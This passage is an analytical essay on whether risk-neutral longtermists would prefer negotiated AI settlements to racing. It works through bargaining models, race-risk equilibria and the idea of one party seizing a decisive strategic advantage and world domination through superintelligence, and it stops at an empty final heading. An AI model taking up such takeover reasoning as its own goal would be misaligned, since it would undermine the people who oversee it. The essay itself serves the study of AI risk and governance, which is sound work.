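# Why risk-neutral longtermists may still prefer AI settlements to racing

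## The choice between a guaranteed share and a race

Advanced AI may open up far more resources than any present economy has, and the companies and states developing it are rivals. They could race to build it first, on the assumption that the winner will control nearly everything. Or they could reach a settlement to share control of the new resources, which would give each party a guaranteed share rather than a chance of winning them all.

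The whole could be very large. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, consider what would follow from superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive ability. They expect it to speed up technology until self-replicating spacecraft can settle other star systems, and they put the number of reachable stars at between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰. That would be enough for something like 10³⁵ biological human lives, or for 10⁵⁸ or more minds running on computers. (The figures assume that the observable universe holds no other intelligent civilisation, and most of this potential would take an extremely long time to realise.)

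One party might get all of it by gaining what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a decisive strategic advantage. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes his description of this as a level of advantages sufficient for one party "to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn write that if moving first brings strong enough benefits, the first superintelligent system, or whoever controls it, could determine the whole future. They present this as a salient possibility and do not claim that it is likely.

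They also warn that a race can damage what the racers want. Developers trying to be first may spend less on safety research, refuse to take time to install and test control methods, and reject any method that makes the system slower or more expensive to run.

Moorhouse sketches a possible settlement in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The United States and China, while neither knows which of them would otherwise gain a decisive strategic advantage, agree on a fixed division of future resources and install automated systems to monitor and enforce it. Actual diplomacy is far more modest, and concerns the dangers of AI rather than the division of its gains. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary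 Scott Bessent on 10 November 2026 described a new dialogue in which the two countries would exchange testing practices and alert each other to serious incidents, but he expected them to keep competing for AI supremacy. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent spoke of an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

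### Why some people value resources linearly

Bostrom and colleagues observe that most people would much rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than take a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of power over none. Both options give the same amount of power on average. Preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average is called risk aversion, and it arises when each further unit of something is worth less than the one before. In Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom gives the everyday example that people are wary of staking all their capital on an even chance of doubling it.

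A calculation in Forethought's appendix shows how risk aversion can give two parties a reason to make a deal. Each has an even chance of ending up with 100 units of resources or 25, and when one gets 100 the other gets 25. They could instead pool the total and take 62.5 units each. If both value resources at their square root, the gamble is worth 7.5 to each of them (the average of 10 and 5) and the pooled share is worth about 7.91, so both gain by agreeing. If they instead value resources in proportion to the amount, the gamble and the pooled share are both worth 62.5, and neither party gains by agreeing.

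A linear valuer considers twice the resources to be twice as valuable at every scale. Linear valuers are therefore risk-neutral about resources. They compare options by the average amount each would deliver and place no value on certainty itself.

Few people feel this way about their own income, but it is a natural position for an impartial longtermist, who counts all welfare equally whenever it occurs and so gives most weight to the far future. Good lives need resources, and twice as many galaxies can support twice as many good lives. If each good life adds as much to the total as the last, a person who adds up welfare will value twice the galaxies twice as highly. Forethought's *Is eutopia the default outcome* explains that, on risk-neutral total utilitarianism, any quantity of value is attainable given enough happy people.

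Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard it would be to reach a near-best future, explains that on such a view each parcel of resources adds to the total value independently of what happens elsewhere, so success in one galaxy doesn't make the next less valuable. The essay puts the number of galaxies that a civilisation from Earth could affect at 20 billion. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would therefore achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future, provided that the other galaxies would not otherwise be put to some extremely good use.

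Someone who judges outcomes by adding up welfare could still dislike gambling with the total. *No Easy Eutopia* addresses this by assuming that moral views obey the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and by defining value so that one prospect is better than another whenever its expected value is higher. Under those assumptions, a view is linear in resources exactly when it is risk-neutral about them.

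One could reject linear valuing by holding that value has a ceiling, but Forethought argues that this changes less than one might expect. The universe is probably enormous and probably contains a vast number of other civilisations. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, everything humanity could ever do would shift the total only slightly, and over a slight shift a curve is nearly a straight line. Similarly, a millionaire who is cautious about large losses has little reason to be cautious about a one-pound bet. The ceiling makes a practical difference only if it applies to humanity's own contribution and is fairly low. Views of this sort have odd consequences. For example, they can imply that one prospect is better than another that has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of goodness and a better chance of reaching some. Still, a person who holds such a view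 is not a linear valuer, and the ordinary case for sharing may be enough for them.

Linear valuation also has an uncomfortable implication, which Forethought acknowledges. A linear valuer would judge a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, vastly better than a guaranteed utopia confined to the solar system. Many people take this as a reason to reject the view. It also makes linear valuers the hard case for a settlement, because a party that would take that gamble will not give up a reasonable chance of everything merely for certainty. How much this matters in practice depends on how much influence people with such preferences will have, and Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* calls linear preferences "reasonably likely".

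### Drexler's argument from abundance

The best-known argument for sharing the gains of advanced AI starts from their size. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk to an effective altruism conference, Drexler (2018) asked his audience to picture two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources, where whatever one gains, the other loses. Growth of 50% helps only a little, because if one party takes 90% of the enlarged stock, the other ends up well below where it began. But if the two began as equals and the stock grows by a factor of a thousand, the party left with 10% holds 200 times what it started with, and the difference between a reasonable share and everything no longer looks worth fighting over.

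The argument depends on an assumption that Drexler made "for illustrative purposes", that utility is the logarithm of resources, so each doubling is worth the same. Starting from half of the original stock, a party that gets 50% of a thousandfold expansion gains about 10 doublings, while a party that gets 90% gains about 10.8. The extra 40% of the total adds less than one doubling, so most of the benefit comes from the expansion itself.

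On a logarithmic scale, going from 50% to 90% of the total is always worth 0.85 of a doubling, however large the total is. Abundance only increases what the parties gain by reaching 50%. A written version of the argument, also titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, addresses this in a note, on the grounds that people judge outcomes relative to their current position. To someone living on $100,000 a year, a rise to $200,000 would matter a great deal, while the choice between $100 million and $200 million would matter much less, even though a logarithm scores the two steps equally. That is plausible as psychology, but it makes the argument depend on returns that diminish faster than logarithmically.

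Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn make a similar argument. They calculate that if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5% of its output would pay every person alive $40,000 a year. A small fraction of such wealth would be enough to achieve many goals, and a party with such goals loses little by leaving the rest to others.

None of this persuades a linear valuer, who never has enough and values 90% 1.8 times as much as 50% at any scale. To see the difference, suppose two parties each start with half of the original stock. One of them can accept a guaranteed 50% of the expanded total or try to seize 90% of it, and if the attempt fails, it is left with what it had at the start. The table gives the chance of success it would need before trying.

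| Growth in total resources | Chance needed, logarithmic valuer | Chance needed, linear valuer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 41% | 29% |
| 1,000 times | 92% | 56% |
| 1,000,000 times | 96% | 56% |

As the total grows, the logarithmic valuer becomes steadily more cautious. The linear valuer's threshold for racing also rises at first, because the starting holding that a loser keeps becomes small relative to the total, but it levels off at five-ninths, the ratio of the secure share to the larger one.

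Drexler's second point, that "greed brings risk", does not depend on diminishing returns. He said that trying to take everything provokes conflict that a fair offer would avoid, and that the expected gain from trying is negative once this risk is included. The written *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* mentions "global destruction" among the possible losses and argues that such losses could easily outweigh the gain from a grossly disproportionate share. This point also applies to people who value resources linearly, since destruction would take away those resources.

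For the logarithmic valuer in the thousandfold case, an 8% chance of falling back to the start is enough to make the attempt not worthwhile. A linear valuer who was otherwise certain of seizing 90% would prefer the guaranteed half only if the chance of losing everything were about 44% or more. Danger can therefore change a linear valuer's choice, but not "easily", because it has to be large in proportion to what the gamble offers. Judging whether it is large enough requires an explicit rule.

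### The basic inequality

Let control of all future resources be worth 1. Assume for now that a rival's victory is worth 0 and that an existential catastrophe is also worth 0. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the standard definition of existential risk, on which such a catastrophe is either extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. (The same article sets out maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that people acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of avoiding such an outcome.)

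Write x_R for the race risk, the probability of existential catastrophe if the parties race. Write p for a party's win probability, its chance of winning given that no catastrophe occurs. To end up with everything, the party must first escape catastrophe, which happens with probability 1 − x_R, and then win. The race is therefore worth p(1 − x_R). A settlement that gives the party a share s of all resources, with no danger attached, is worth s. The linear valuer accepts when

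s > p(1 − x_R).

A settlement will probably not remove all danger, because somebody still has to build advanced AI and may build it badly. Write x_S for the settlement risk, the probability of existential catastrophe if the parties settle. The rule becomes

s(1 − x_S) > p(1 − x_R).

If a party has an even chance of winning (p = 0.5) a race that carries a 20% risk of catastrophe (x_R = 0.2), racing is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 of future resources. The party should therefore accept any fully safe share above 40%. This threshold is its reservation share, the smallest share it would accept instead of racing. If the settlement carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, the reservation share rises to 0.40 ÷ 0.95, or about 42%. A rival in the same position has the same reservation share, so the bargaining range, the set of divisions that both prefer to racing, then runs from about 42% to 58%.

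The rule can also run the other way, from an offer to the danger that would justify taking it:

x_R > 1 − s(1 − x_S)/p.

If the same party could get only 45%, a perfectly safe settlement would be worth accepting once the race risk exceeded 10%. If the settlement carried a 5% risk, the race risk would have to exceed 14.5%.

The size of the prize does not affect the decision, because if the reachable universe turned out to hold twice as many galaxies, both sides of the inequality would double. Any danger that the parties would face equally whether they race or settle also cancels out. When x_R equals x_S, the rule reduces to s > p, and a linear valuer with an even chance of winning is indifferent between racing and an even split.

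The rule assumes that the loser of a race gets nothing of value, and that nobody does after a catastrophe, even if AI systems survive it and build something of their own. It also assumes that both sides agree on the probabilities and that neither uses threats to improve its terms. The settlement must also hold without enforcement problems, and a party with a tenth of the resources must be able to achieve a tenth of what it could with all of them.

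## Tomasik's bargain: indifference without catastrophe risk, agreement with it

When racing is no more dangerous than settling, a linear valuer should accept a share of the future only if that share exceeds its chance of winning. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, starts from this rule and asks how factions with different values might divide the future. In his main example, one ideology wants to preserve natural ecosystems as they are, and the other wants to reduce wild-animal suffering even if that means eliminating most wild habitat. Both are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work, and the winner can impose its values on everything within reach.

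Each side has a 50% chance of winning. Tomasik scores victory as 100 and defeat as 0, so racing is worth 50 to each. But their values are not exact opposites, because the ecologists may care more about variety and large, majestic animals than about the number of insects. The welfarists could therefore offer to eliminate 60% of suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and the ecologists might consider the result about 60% as good as complete victory. Each side would then have 60 for certain instead of an average of 50.

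How much a faction can demand therefore depends on its chance of winning. Tomasik admits that this rewards power rather than fairness. He also stresses that a faction's chance of eventually winning may not match its present strength. The movement to reduce wild-animal suffering is small but could grow, so he thinks it should not settle early for minor concessions, much as the founders of a promising company may refuse an early buyout offer.

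The gain in the ecologists' case comes from the overlap between the two sides' values. Tomasik also describes rivals with no overlap, one of which wants only paperclips and the other only staples. The paperclip maximiser has twice the power, so a division in proportion to power gives it two-thirds of all resources. In a footnote he observes that risk-neutral rivals with wholly exclusive values gain nothing from this deal. They are indifferent between a guaranteed 2/3 : 1/3 split and 2/3 : 1/3 odds of winning everything. (They could still gain if they needed different resources and exchanged them.)

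Such rivals can agree on only one division, because the paperclip maximiser will not take less than two-thirds and the staple maximiser will not take less than one-third. Even a small chance that the agreement would fail would make both prefer the race.

### Fearon's range of deals

Political scientists face a similar puzzle about war. Fighting is expensive, so two states should be able to find a division that both prefer to fighting, yet wars happen. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) illustrates the puzzle with two parties who can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Either can instead choose war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is then worth $30 to each side (0.5 × 100 − 20), so any split that gives each side more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting.

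Suppose more generally that state A would win a war against state B with probability p, and that the war would do c_A of damage to A and c_B to B, measured as fractions of the value of what they are fighting over. If both are risk-neutral, A prefers any share above p − c_A to war, and B prefers any settlement that gives A less than p + c_B, so the bargaining range is c_A + c_B wide. Risk aversion widens the range, but Fearon's result doesn't require it, which is why the result matters for linear valuers.

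Fearon assumes that both states know there is some true probability of victory, that neither prefers gambling, and that they can divide the thing in dispute finely enough to reach a point inside the range. Resources spread over billions of galaxies should satisfy the last condition easily.

A catastrophe differs from the war costs in Fearon's example because it destroys the prize itself, so the likely winner loses more than the likely loser. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses a version of the model that fits this better. War destroys a fraction d of the disputed territory, which makes fighting worth p(1 − d) to one state and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the other. Avoiding war saves d. In an AI race, the parties lose the whole prize with probability x_R and otherwise keep all of it. But a linear valuer cares only about the average loss, and so considers a race with a 20% risk of catastrophe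 as destructive as a war that is certain to ruin a fifth of the territory.

### What catastrophe risk adds

Tomasik's payoffs don't include this loss. A companion essay, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), discusses how an arms race makes AI less safe but doesn't factor that danger into the bargain.

Doing so takes one step. Let two linear valuers agree that one has win probability p and the other 1 − p, and let the settlement itself be safe. Their reservation shares are p(1 − x_R) and (1 − p)(1 − x_R). Added together, these come to

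p(1 − x_R) + (1 − p)(1 − x_R) = 1 − x_R.

The parties can divide the remaining x_R however they like, and both will still prefer the deal to the race. The bargaining range is x_R wide, and the odds of winning affect only where it lies. If racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the paperclip maximiser will accept any share above 60% and the staple maximiser any share above 30%. The 2/3 : 1/3 split that left them indifferent without that risk now gives each about 11% more than racing would.

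If the settlement also carries a risk x_S, the width of the range becomes (x_R − x_S)/(1 − x_S). With a 20% race risk and a 5% settlement risk, this is about 16%, as found earlier.

Any extra danger from racing creates some room for a deal. A 1% difference in risk leaves a bargaining range of only 1%, but that still matters to a linear valuer, since 1% of 20 billion galaxies is 200 million galaxies. The ordinary expense of negotiating is negligible by comparison. However, a risk to even a small fraction of the prize could eliminate such a narrow range, such as a 2% chance that a rival cheats and takes everything.

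### Dividing what the parties save

Suppose one party has an 80% chance of winning and the race risk is 20%. The reservation shares are 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the stronger party and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the weaker one, which leaves 0.20 to divide.

One standard answer is the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. It chooses the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, where each side's gain is what it gets from the deal minus what it would get without one. When both value resources linearly and the total is fixed, the product is largest when the gains are equal. Each party therefore receives its reservation share plus 0.10, so the stronger party gets 0.74 and the weaker one 0.26. (The Shapley value, another rule that Tomasik mentions, gives the same answer when there are only two parties.)

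Tomasik also works out a Nash solution for 80–20 odds, but for the ecologists and the welfarists, whose race carries no risk of catastrophe. They score about 88 and 34 out of 100, which is 8 and 14 more than they would get from racing. The scores add up to more than 100 because each side can concede things that matter more to the other. Linear valuers with exclusive goals cannot make such trades, so all their gains come from avoiding the catastrophe.

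In the table, the odds stay at 80–20 while the race risk varies. The last column gives the highest win probability at which a party would still accept half, and it applies to any pair of rivals.

| Race risk | Reservation shares | Nash split | Highest p that accepts an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.76 and 0.19 | 0.785 and 0.215 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 0.64 and 0.16 | 0.74 and 0.26 | 0.625 |
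| 50% | 0.40 and 0.10 | 0.65 and 0.35 | 1.00 |

An equal split is an obvious proposal for a treaty. If racing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, both sides will accept that split only if neither has more than a 62.5% chance of winning a race that avoids catastrophe. A party with an 80% chance would accept it only if it believed the risk was at least 37.5%.

As the danger grows, the Nash split moves towards equality. The stronger party has more to lose from a catastrophe (at a 20% race risk, it loses 0.16 in expectation and the weaker party loses 0.04), so it gives up more to avoid one. It might argue that a fair division would follow the 80-to-20 odds, which would give it four times the weaker party's gain. Both divisions lie within the range, so the inequality doesn't determine which one to use. Tomasik makes the same point about his table of possible deals. If one side insists on its share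 under any deal, the other can only take less than its own share or wreck the agreement, so every deal is stable.

### Rivals who would rather gamble

Tomasik says an agent would turn down a proportional split even at fair odds if it had increasing returns, meaning that twice the resources were worth more than twice as much to it. His example is someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. To this person, a 50% chance of using all the matter in reach to build one brain is worth half of the maximum, while a guaranteed half of the matter is worth only a quarter. They would need about 71% of the matter to give up even odds, so no split could satisfy two such rivals.

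Tomasik thinks such agents are rare, though he advises caution about the possibility. Fearon also doubts that many state leaders have preferred such gambles, and compares one who did to a compulsive gambler.

Catastrophe risk can bring these rivals to an equal split too, but it has to be much larger. With even odds and values that rise with the square of resources, both accept half only if the risk of catastrophe from racing exceeds 50%. If values rise with the power 1.5 instead, about 29% is enough. If one rival has squared values and the other has linear values, both can accept some division at about 24%. *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, a set of lecture notes on Fearon's model, contains a similar calculation for war. With 40–60 odds and war costs of 0.2 for each side, a bargaining range still exists when both nations' values follow the power 1.5, but disappears when they follow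 the square.

Powell, however, argues that such rivals always have a deal they prefer to fighting, because they can draw lots with the same odds they have in the war and avoid the destruction. In an AI race with even odds and a 20% race risk, the rivals would develop AGI carefully and then draw lots for all of it. Each would have a 50% chance of everything instead of a 40% chance, which is better however steeply their returns increase. Powell compares this to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of going to court but only works if the loser has to accept the result. The loser of a draw for the entire future would have every reason to reject it, so the obstacle for gamblers is keeping the deal rather than finding one they both prefer.

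### When both sides expect to win

So far the two win probabilities have added up to one. Real rivals may each believe that they are ahead. If each thinks it has a 60% chance, each demands at least 0.6(1 − x_R), and the two demands fit within the total only if 1.2(1 − x_R) is less than 1. That requires a race risk above about 17%. For any two estimates p_A and p_B that add up to more than one, the condition is

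x_R > 1 − 1/(p_A + p_B).

If each side puts its chance of winning at 55%, a catastrophe risk of about 9% from racing is enough for both to prefer a settlement. At 70% each, the risk must be about 29%, and if both are certain of winning, it must be more than 50%. Overconfidence can also prevent agreement in Fearon's $100 example, where two sides who are sure of victory each value war at $80, so no division of the $100 can satisfy both.

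Fearon asks how rational parties could reach such estimates. He follows the game theorist John Harsanyi, who argued that rational people with the same information should assign the same probability to an event. On this view, fully rational rivals can disagree only because of private information, which in an AI race would include what a developer's unreleased models can do. The rivals could try to resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know, but each gets better terms by appearing stronger than it is.

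A small example shows how this can cause a race even when a deal is available. Suppose the race risk is 20%, and one party must make an offer to a rival whose chance of winning is either 50% or 20%. The rival knows which, but the proposer considers the two equally likely. A strong rival will accept 40% and a weak one will accept 16%. If the proposer offers 40%, it is certain of agreement and keeps 60%. If it offers 16%, it keeps 84% when the rival is weak and enters a race worth 40% to it when the rival is strong, so it averages 62%. A linear valuer therefore makes the lower offer and accepts a 50% chance of a race. The rival cannot settle the matter by saying it is strong, because a weak rival would gain another 24% of all resources if the proposer believed the same claim.

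Powell describes the general problem as a trade-off between risk and return, in which a larger offer is more likely to succeed but leaves less for the side making it. In this example, the generous offer becomes better once the race risk exceeds about 23%.

The lecture notes estimate how often private information leads to war. In their example, one nation seizes some territory from another, which can accept the loss or fight. If the first nation doesn't know what war would cost the second, war follows about 21% of the time on average. If it also doesn't know how the second rates its own chance of victory, the figure rises to about 34%. Both averages treat every combination of costs and odds as equally likely, so they don't forecast any real dispute, but they suggest that uncertainty about strength makes war considerably more likely.

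### When one side is more worried

Suppose two rivals agree that each has an even chance of winning the race, but one thinks racing carries a 30% risk of catastrophe and the other thinks 2%. The first values the race at 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and the second values it at 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49. Their reservation shares add up to 0.84, which is less than 1, so a settlement can still give both more than they expect from racing.

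The worried side will probably get the smaller share, because it has the lower reservation share and more to fear if the talks fail. Under the Nash solution it gets 43% and its rival gets 57%, although both have the same chance of winning the race. If both had put the race risk at 30%, they would have split equally. The worried side therefore has a reason to share evidence of danger with its rival, beyond any wish to prevent the catastrophe, and the rival has a reason not to admit that the evidence convinced it.

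When the parties agree about the odds of winning, the width of the range of acceptable deals is the average of their two risk estimates, weighted by each party's chance of winning, so the leader's estimate counts for more. With 80–20 odds, the range is about 24% of all resources if the leader puts the risk at 30% and the weaker party puts it at 2%, but only about 8% if their estimates are reversed. Optimism about winning and disagreement about the risk can together rule out a deal. If each side thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, and one puts the risk at 30% and the other at 2%, they demand 42% and 58.8% of all resources, which add up to 100.8%.

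The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines how two states, worried or unworried, choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing when they can't trade shares of resources. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and a state's choice depends on how bad it believes losing control would be, compared with the benefit of winning safely. Under some conditions the leader pauses, because it fears catastrophe and would probably win anyway, while the state behind it races because it sees a small chance to overtake. Bargaining over shares could help in such a case. A leader with an 80% chance of winning who puts the risk of catastrophe from a race at 30% would give up as much as 44% of all resources for a safe settlement, and a weaker rival who puts the risk at 2% would accept anything above 19.6%.

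A deal that both sides prefer will not stop a race by itself. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players who are already racing and must each decide when to deploy AGI. A catastrophe would ruin both the player who deployed and the player who waited, so the loss appears in both payoffs and cancels out of the decision. Tan finds that the players may deploy even when they expect a net loss from doing so, and that this happens under more conditions when the catastrophe is worse. This is compatible with the bargaining range because the range measures what the two would gain by stopping together, while a player who waits alone is still exposed to the rival's mistakes and gets almost nothing if the rival succeeds. One of Tan's remedies is to guarantee the second player a large enough share of the prize that neither needs to deploy first.

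## Two models of how much danger a race adds

In the calculations so far, the parties took the race risk as given. But it depends partly on what they do, because a developer that skips precautions may finish sooner. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which the danger results from the racers' choices. The model lets one calculate x_R from the number of competitors, the advantage they gain by skimping on safety, and how much they mind losing.

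### How careful a racing team chooses to be

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team also chooses a safety level, σ, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − σ, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The outcome then depends only on the winner's σ, which is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

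The parameter μ sets how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is large, the most able team usually wins, and a team gains little by dropping precautions. If μ is close to 0, the most reckless team nearly always wins.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e = 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The basic inequality assumes e = 1, since it gives a rival's victory no value.

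Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this was close to reality, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. The researchers looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Because the teams are all alike, they choose the same σ, and each wins with probability 1/n.

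Now let one team reduce its safety by a tiny amount ε. This has two effects on its prospects:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, because it overtakes any team that was leading it by less than ε. Winning rather than losing is worth σe to it, so it gains εσe/μ.
- With probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and its victory is now more likely to end in disaster. This costs it ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so σe/μ = 1/n, which gives

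σ = μ/(ne).

If μ/(ne) is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, the race risk is x_R = 1 − μ/(ne). Extra teams make the race more dangerous because a team that will probably lose has less reason to make its own victory safe, while the advantage from reducing precautions stays at ε/μ.

The table shows what this means for linear valuers who give a rival's win no value (e = 1), with μ set at 1.6.

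| Teams | Safety level σ | Race risk x_R | Value of racing to each team | Value of a safe equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 20% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 47% | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 68% | 0.06 | 0.20 |

With two teams, this is the same race as in the first worked example, with even odds and a 20% risk of catastrophe. With four teams, each has a 25% chance of winning and a 40% chance of surviving the race, so racing is worth 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10 of all future resources to each team. A safe equal split would give each team 0.25, two and a half times as much. The four reservation shares add up to only 40%, and the teams can divide the other 60% however they like.

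These results depend heavily on μ, and nobody knows how to measure it for AI. If μ were 4, four teams would take full precautions and racing would add no danger. If it were 0.8, even two teams would run a 60% risk. The model therefore helps show which features of a race make it dangerous, but its percentages are not forecasts.

### How enmity creates a reason to settle

A party that places no value on a rival's victory takes fewer precautions, and the added danger gives it a stronger reason to settle. Suppose two teams with μ = 1.6 each consider the other's success half as good as their own (e = 0.5). Both take full precautions, so racing gives each an even chance of 1 or 0.5, which is worth 0.75 on average. An equal split is also worth 0.75, because each team puts half value on its rival's share, so neither gains by settling. If e rises to 1, each team places no value on the other's success.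 The race then has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and an equal split is worth 25% more than racing.

Enmity makes a settlement more valuable relative to the race, but it doesn't make the parties easier to bargain with, because each must receive something. With four teams, and again with μ = 1.6 and e = 0.5, the race risk is 20% and racing is worth 0.5 to each team. A rival's safe victory is also worth 0.5, so each team would be as happy to let a careful rival take everything as to race. With e = 1, each team holds out for a share of at least 10%, even though the race is three times as dangerous.

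### What happens when teams learn their strength

Knowing more about each other's strength might help rivals agree on terms, but Armstrong and colleagues found that it makes racing more dangerous.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses σ = x/(ne − e + 1), which is x/n when e = 1. Weak teams take the fewest precautions because they have little chance of winning any other way. If all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to slightly below σ − Δ. This isn't worthwhile if the leader keeps its safety down to Δ/e, so a leader with a small lead takes few precautions. The paper's formulas give these race risks when e = 1 and μ = 1.6:

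| What each team knows | Two teams | Four teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 20% | 60% |
| Only its own | 47% | 68% |
| Everyone's | 49% | 68% |

In every version of the model, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. But when both μ and enmity are low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own. With two teams, μ = 0.4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 60% if neither team knows either capability, 82% if each knows only its own and 73% if each knows both.

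Whether teams will settle also depends on what they know about their capabilities. Before two teams learn their capabilities, both prefer a safe equal split to the race. Once each learns its own, a strong team may do better by racing. With μ = 1.6 and e = 1, a team of capability x wins with probability x/1.6, and its AI is then safe with probability x/2, so racing is worth x²/3.2. That is more than the one half it would get from an equal split when x is above about 1.26, which is true of roughly one team in five. If both capabilities are public, a leader with a lead of 0.3 is certain to finish first, but its AI has only a 30% chance of being safe. The leader should accept any safe share above 30%, and the other team should accept any share. About 14% of the time, the lead is 1 or more. The leader can then take full precautions and still win, so it has no reason to offer anything.

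This suggests negotiating an equal split early, while everyone is still uncertain. Waiting may not always be harmful, though. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* extends the same model to firms that promise to share the winner's gains, and finds that when all capabilities are public, firms would often rationally join a wider range of sharing agreements than they would have joined earlier. A firm that makes such a promise early will therefore usually still want to keep it when it learns more about the competition.

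Knowing the size of a rival's lead also differs from having access to its discoveries. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing AI developers and finds that if each published every advance immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would choose together. Actual open-model releases fall well short of this because they come late and developers keep some research private. Gan also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. Secrecy can therefore make racers more careful but an agreement between them harder to maintain.

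### Firms that race when winning is a bad bet

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that must divide limited resources between speed and safety. A firm that spends more on speed is more likely to reach AGI first, but has less left for preventing a catastrophe. Shifting resources to safety reduces that risk but delays AGI. Being first is extremely valuable, and a catastrophe harms every firm, including those that took no part.

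In the model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra competitors usually increase the danger. In their model, however, the only benefit of giving up precautions was a better chance of winning, and when AGI arrived played no role.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that once the number of firms passes a critical market size, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that does it. Firms continue to race even then. In an account of the work by the university's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda gives much the same reason as Tan, which is that staying out doesn't protect a firm from a rival's catastrophe.

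Suppose, for example, that each firm values a safe victory at 100, a catastrophe at −50, and either a rival's safe victory or a world without AGI at 0. AGI carries a 70% risk of catastrophe no matter who builds it. Building AGI is then worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5, so each firm would prefer that nobody built it. But if a rival is certain to go ahead, staying out is worth −35, which is worse than the −20 from joining the race with an even chance of being first.

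Such a race can't have a negative value for a linear valuer who scores both a catastrophe and a rival's win as 0, but it can still be worth less to them than the safe equal split they could have had.

The critical market size also affects whether governments should restrict computing power or other resources. Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they have room to spend more on precautions, but in a crowded market it makes AGI more dangerous. Dziuda suggested both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

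More rivals don't always make a race worse. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three co-authors, models players who choose how much to restrain a risky technology. Looser restraints improve a player's chance of winning, and the loosest restraints determine the risk for everyone. Polborn finds that players are most reckless when there are only two, because a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner when there are many.

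That finding applies to players who care much more about surviving than about winning. Let π be how much better winning is than losing, divided by how much worse a catastrophe is than losing. It follows from Polborn's equilibrium condition that the incentive to be reckless is proportional to

(n − 1)π / (n(n + π)).

The incentive is about a quarter weaker with four rivals than with two if π is 0.1, but almost 30% stronger if π is 10. For a linear valuer who considers losing no better than a catastrophe, π is infinite and each extra rival increases the incentive. The physicist Arthur Compton, who helped lead the American atomic bomb project, took a position at the opposite extreme, which Polborn treats as π = 0. Compton recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending human life.

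In this model, players with different values of π still end up with the same restraints. Anyone more careful than the most reckless player reduces their own chance of winning without making the world safer. The player who most wants to win therefore limits everyone's restraint, so a single linear valuer could draw more cautious rivals into a very dangerous race.

### Why nobody stops alone

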